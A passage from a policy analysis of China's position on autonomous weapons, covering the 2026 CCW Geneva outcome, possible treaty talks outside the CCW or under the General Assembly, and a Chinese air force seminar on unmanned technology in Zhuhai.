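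China's earlier statements are consistent with either course. In 2018 it had offered to negotiate a protocol, so it had already accepted the word "negotiate", which Russia refused in 2026. By 2025 it wanted the parties to agree on a definition first, and they still had not done so in November 2026. So China could have called the proposal premature without contradicting its latest position, though it would have had to explain why eight more years of talks had not been enough.

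The outcome fits China's stated preferences well. The work stays in the CCW, which China calls the most appropriate forum, the parties will proceed by consensus, and the definition remains open for discussion. At different times, China has described its position as wanting a binding rule on human control and as wanting to affirm the principle while choosing its own measures. The Geneva outcome set back the first aim considerably but not the second.

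*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, accuses both China and the United States of abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. The charge fits China's refusal to endorse the A Coruña declaration better than its record at the UN, where it has continued to take part in the talks.

China may face a harder test if the supporters of a treaty leave the CCW. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people will now have to act elsewhere. Groups of states did so after consensus failed in the CCW, negotiating the treaties on antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China has joined neither, and it could dismiss another such treaty as the work of a bloc, in line with its 2025 white paper.

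Negotiations under the General Assembly would be more awkward for Beijing. They would take place at the UN and be open to every member, as China says rule-making should be, but a majority could adopt the result by vote. China usually asks for both a UN role and consensus, so it has not had to say which matters more. Staying away from such negotiations would suggest that it cares more about being able to block an agreement than about the UN's role.

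### The air force at Zhuhai

On December 6, the Chinese air force held a seminar on unmanned and intelligent technology in the southern city of Zhuhai, with representatives of more than 30 countries. According to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026), an air force official called for closer communication on policy, coordination on rules, exchanges of experience and an "open, inclusive and multilateral platform" for cooperation. The report does not mention human control, the UN or the Geneva conference that had ended two weeks earlier.

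A short news report is too little evidence of a change of policy, especially since the Defense Ministry had demanded human control of weapons in March. But the seminar was an obvious occasion to repeat the demand, because it brought together the officers who operate unmanned aircraft, whereas China's diplomats mostly address other diplomats. An air force could also have told these guests how it trains its drone operators or what its aircraft do when they lose contact, without revealing anything about a particular operation.

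The organizers also showed unmanned products at the seminar, and participants shared their experience with modular design and low-cost development. The seminar took place on the eve of China's largest air show, where foreign delegations look at Chinese aircraft and weapons. China's 2021 position paper had asked states to limit the proliferation of military AI. Cheap, modular drones are easy to adapt and produce in large numbers, so their spread would be among the hardest to limit. After China sells a drone, the buyer decides how closely a person supervises it.
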